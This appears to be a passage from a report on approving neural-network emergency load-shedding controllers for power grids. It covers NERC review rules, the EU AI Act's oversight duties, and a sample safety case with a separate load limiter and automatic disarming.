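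A second computer would catch a hardware fault, but two copies of the same policy would make the same bad decision from the same measurements. Such a decision is a design error rather than a malfunction, and the coordinator is supposed to find design errors by checking that the logic matches the right actions to the right conditions. An engineer can check a fixed relay rule by reading it, but for a network with 75,000 weights, the coordinator would have to rely on tests and on whatever properties a verifier could prove.

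The standard also requires the grid to meet the performance requirements for an event if a component of the scheme fails when the scheme is needed. Existing relays might be enough to meet WECC's 20-second recovery requirement, but often not the much stricter curve used in the load-shedding experiments. Some schemes are exempt from both requirements because they cannot cause or contribute to a wider collapse. NERC gives central load shedding for a contained area as an example, so a controller for one city might qualify. The Texas controller probably would not, because it covers four cities and shed about 1,300 MW in one simulated case.

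Updates are a problem because any change to a scheme's logic, other than correcting an error, requires a new review. A utility can change a threshold without one, for example by arming a scheme when the flow on two lines reaches 450 MW instead of 500. Retraining the neural network almost certainly counts as changing the logic. Hourly adaptation changes only a vector of a few numbers, but those numbers affect which customers lose power. A separate four-month review for each hourly update would be impossible, so a utility could ask the coordinator to approve a set of tested vectors and the rule for choosing among them.

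After the controller acts, or fails to act when it should, its owner has to determine whether conditions justified the action, whether it worked, whether it had harmful side effects, and whether the scheme responded as designed. The last question is hard to answer for a neural network because its designers specify a reward, not a response to each event, so the owner and the coordinator should agree on what would count as a wrong response before the controller enters service.

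### Advisory guidance and the European AI Act

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations is advisory, so a utility can depart from it without breaking a rule. In December 2025, American, Australian and other cybersecurity agencies issued guidance, also advisory, for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It recommends human oversight and a safe fallback if the AI fails. A utility could still use these documents to decide what evidence to give the coordinator.

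The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. An emergency load-shedding controller probably qualifies because it is meant to protect the grid from collapse, though a demand forecast for a control room might not. The supplier of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, and show that it is accurate, robust and secure. An amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

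The Act also requires effective human oversight, including a way to stop the system. For an emergency controller, this has to mean that people control when it is armed, rather than approve each command. The Act is less strict about updates than the North American standard. A system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that its supplier planned and documented in the original assessment. This would favour an approved set of vectors over unrestricted retraining.

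### Better than the relays, or safe within stated limits

Neither set of rules specifies how well a learned controller must perform. One view is that it should perform better than the protection it replaces. Huang and colleagues compare their controllers mainly with fixed relays. This comparison is reasonable because utilities already accept relays that shed load too late or in the wrong place. If a learned controller would prevent many of those failures, waiting for a perfect one would also harm customers.

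The objection is that an average can hide a new kind of disaster. Suppose relays fail in 100 of 1,000 emergencies, and each failure leaves 500 MW of customers without power. A learned controller fails in only ten. Nine of those failures also disconnect 500 MW each, but the other blacks out a whole grid with 50,000 MW of demand. The relays' failures add up to 50,000 MW and the controller's to 54,500 MW, so the controller does more harm. This is a real concern for central control, because a faulty policy can disconnect customers in four cities, while a faulty relay affects one bus.

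The other view is that designers should prove the controller safe within stated limits before it acts. This fits the NERC standard, which requires the grid to remain stable after any single malfunction, however well the scheme performs on average. It also gives operators a clear rule for when to disarm the controller. But no published proof covers load shedding on a grid of realistic size, and fixed relays have never been required to have one. A proof would hold only for the equipment in its model, and its limits could be so narrow that they exclude the hottest afternoons, when the controller would be most useful.

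The strict standard makes most sense for harm that the controller could cause on a grid that would have been fine without it. A utility can limit this harm with a fairly simple device that caps the total load shed, and engineers can analyse that device without understanding the neural network. For emergencies that the relays would also have handled poorly, it is fairer to compare the controller with the relays, provided that the relays stay in service and the utility counts the cases where only the controller fails. Requiring a full proof of voltage recovery would probably keep learned controllers off the grid for many years, including some that would prevent blackouts.

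### A safety case for one controller

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a utility wants to use a learned controller at 46 substations around one city from June to September. It would have to support three claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It sheds load needlessly less than once in ten years | 12,000 independent simulated faults that need no shedding, all without a false command, and a clean summer running beside the grid | Real measurements may fail in ways that the tests left out |
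| It restores voltage more often than the relays, and rarely fails where they succeed | New faults and operating conditions, altered motor models, and a search for failures | Real air conditioners may stall or disconnect differently |
| If it fails, it cannot disconnect more than 300 MW | Hardware tests of a separate limiter, and simulations of a sudden 300 MW loss at many different hours | Someone may set the limiter wrongly or tamper with it |

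The figure of 12,000 faults comes from applying the rule of three to a grid with 400 harmless faults a year. The Texas policy would miss this target by a factor of about ten. Repeating 60 faults under 200 operating conditions would not count as 12,000 independent tests.

The limiter has to check the total load to be shed before it passes on any command. If each substation carried 50 MW, the controller could order 460 MW of shedding in a single step, so adding up the load afterwards would be too late. The simulations of a 300 MW loss should include mild nights as well as hot afternoons, because voltage is more likely to rise too far when demand is low. If a 300 MW loss were dangerous at some hours, the utility would need a lower cap for those hours.

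The operating limits should be conditions that software can check continuously. The controller might be armed only when load, solar output and the number of conventional generators in service are within the tested range, and when the network is either intact or missing one line from an approved list. It would not be allowed to act on feeders that supply hospitals or export solar power. The utility should also report how often these limits disarm the controller. If they exclude only the hottest 2% of summer hours, the controller could still miss half of the emergencies it was meant for.

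The largest remaining doubt is whether the simulator represents customers' motors and inverters correctly. More tests in the same simulator cannot resolve this doubt, but the utility could reduce it by replaying local disturbances, testing with motor models from several sources, and starting with a cap well below 300 MW. After each real operation, engineers would raise the cap only if the measured recovery fell within the simulated range.

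Software should disarm the controller automatically when the grid leaves the operating limits or too many measurements are missing. The utility should withdraw it until engineers have investigated events such as a single needless disconnection, a recovery outside the simulated range, or the discovery that power plants use protection settings different from those in the model, as some did in Spain. The existing relays would keep their settings, so withdrawing the controller would leave the grid with the protection it had before.

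The approval should also expire on 30 September. To renew it for the following summer, the utility would have to show that its simulator still matches the grid, including the solar panels and air conditioners that customers installed since the last tests.
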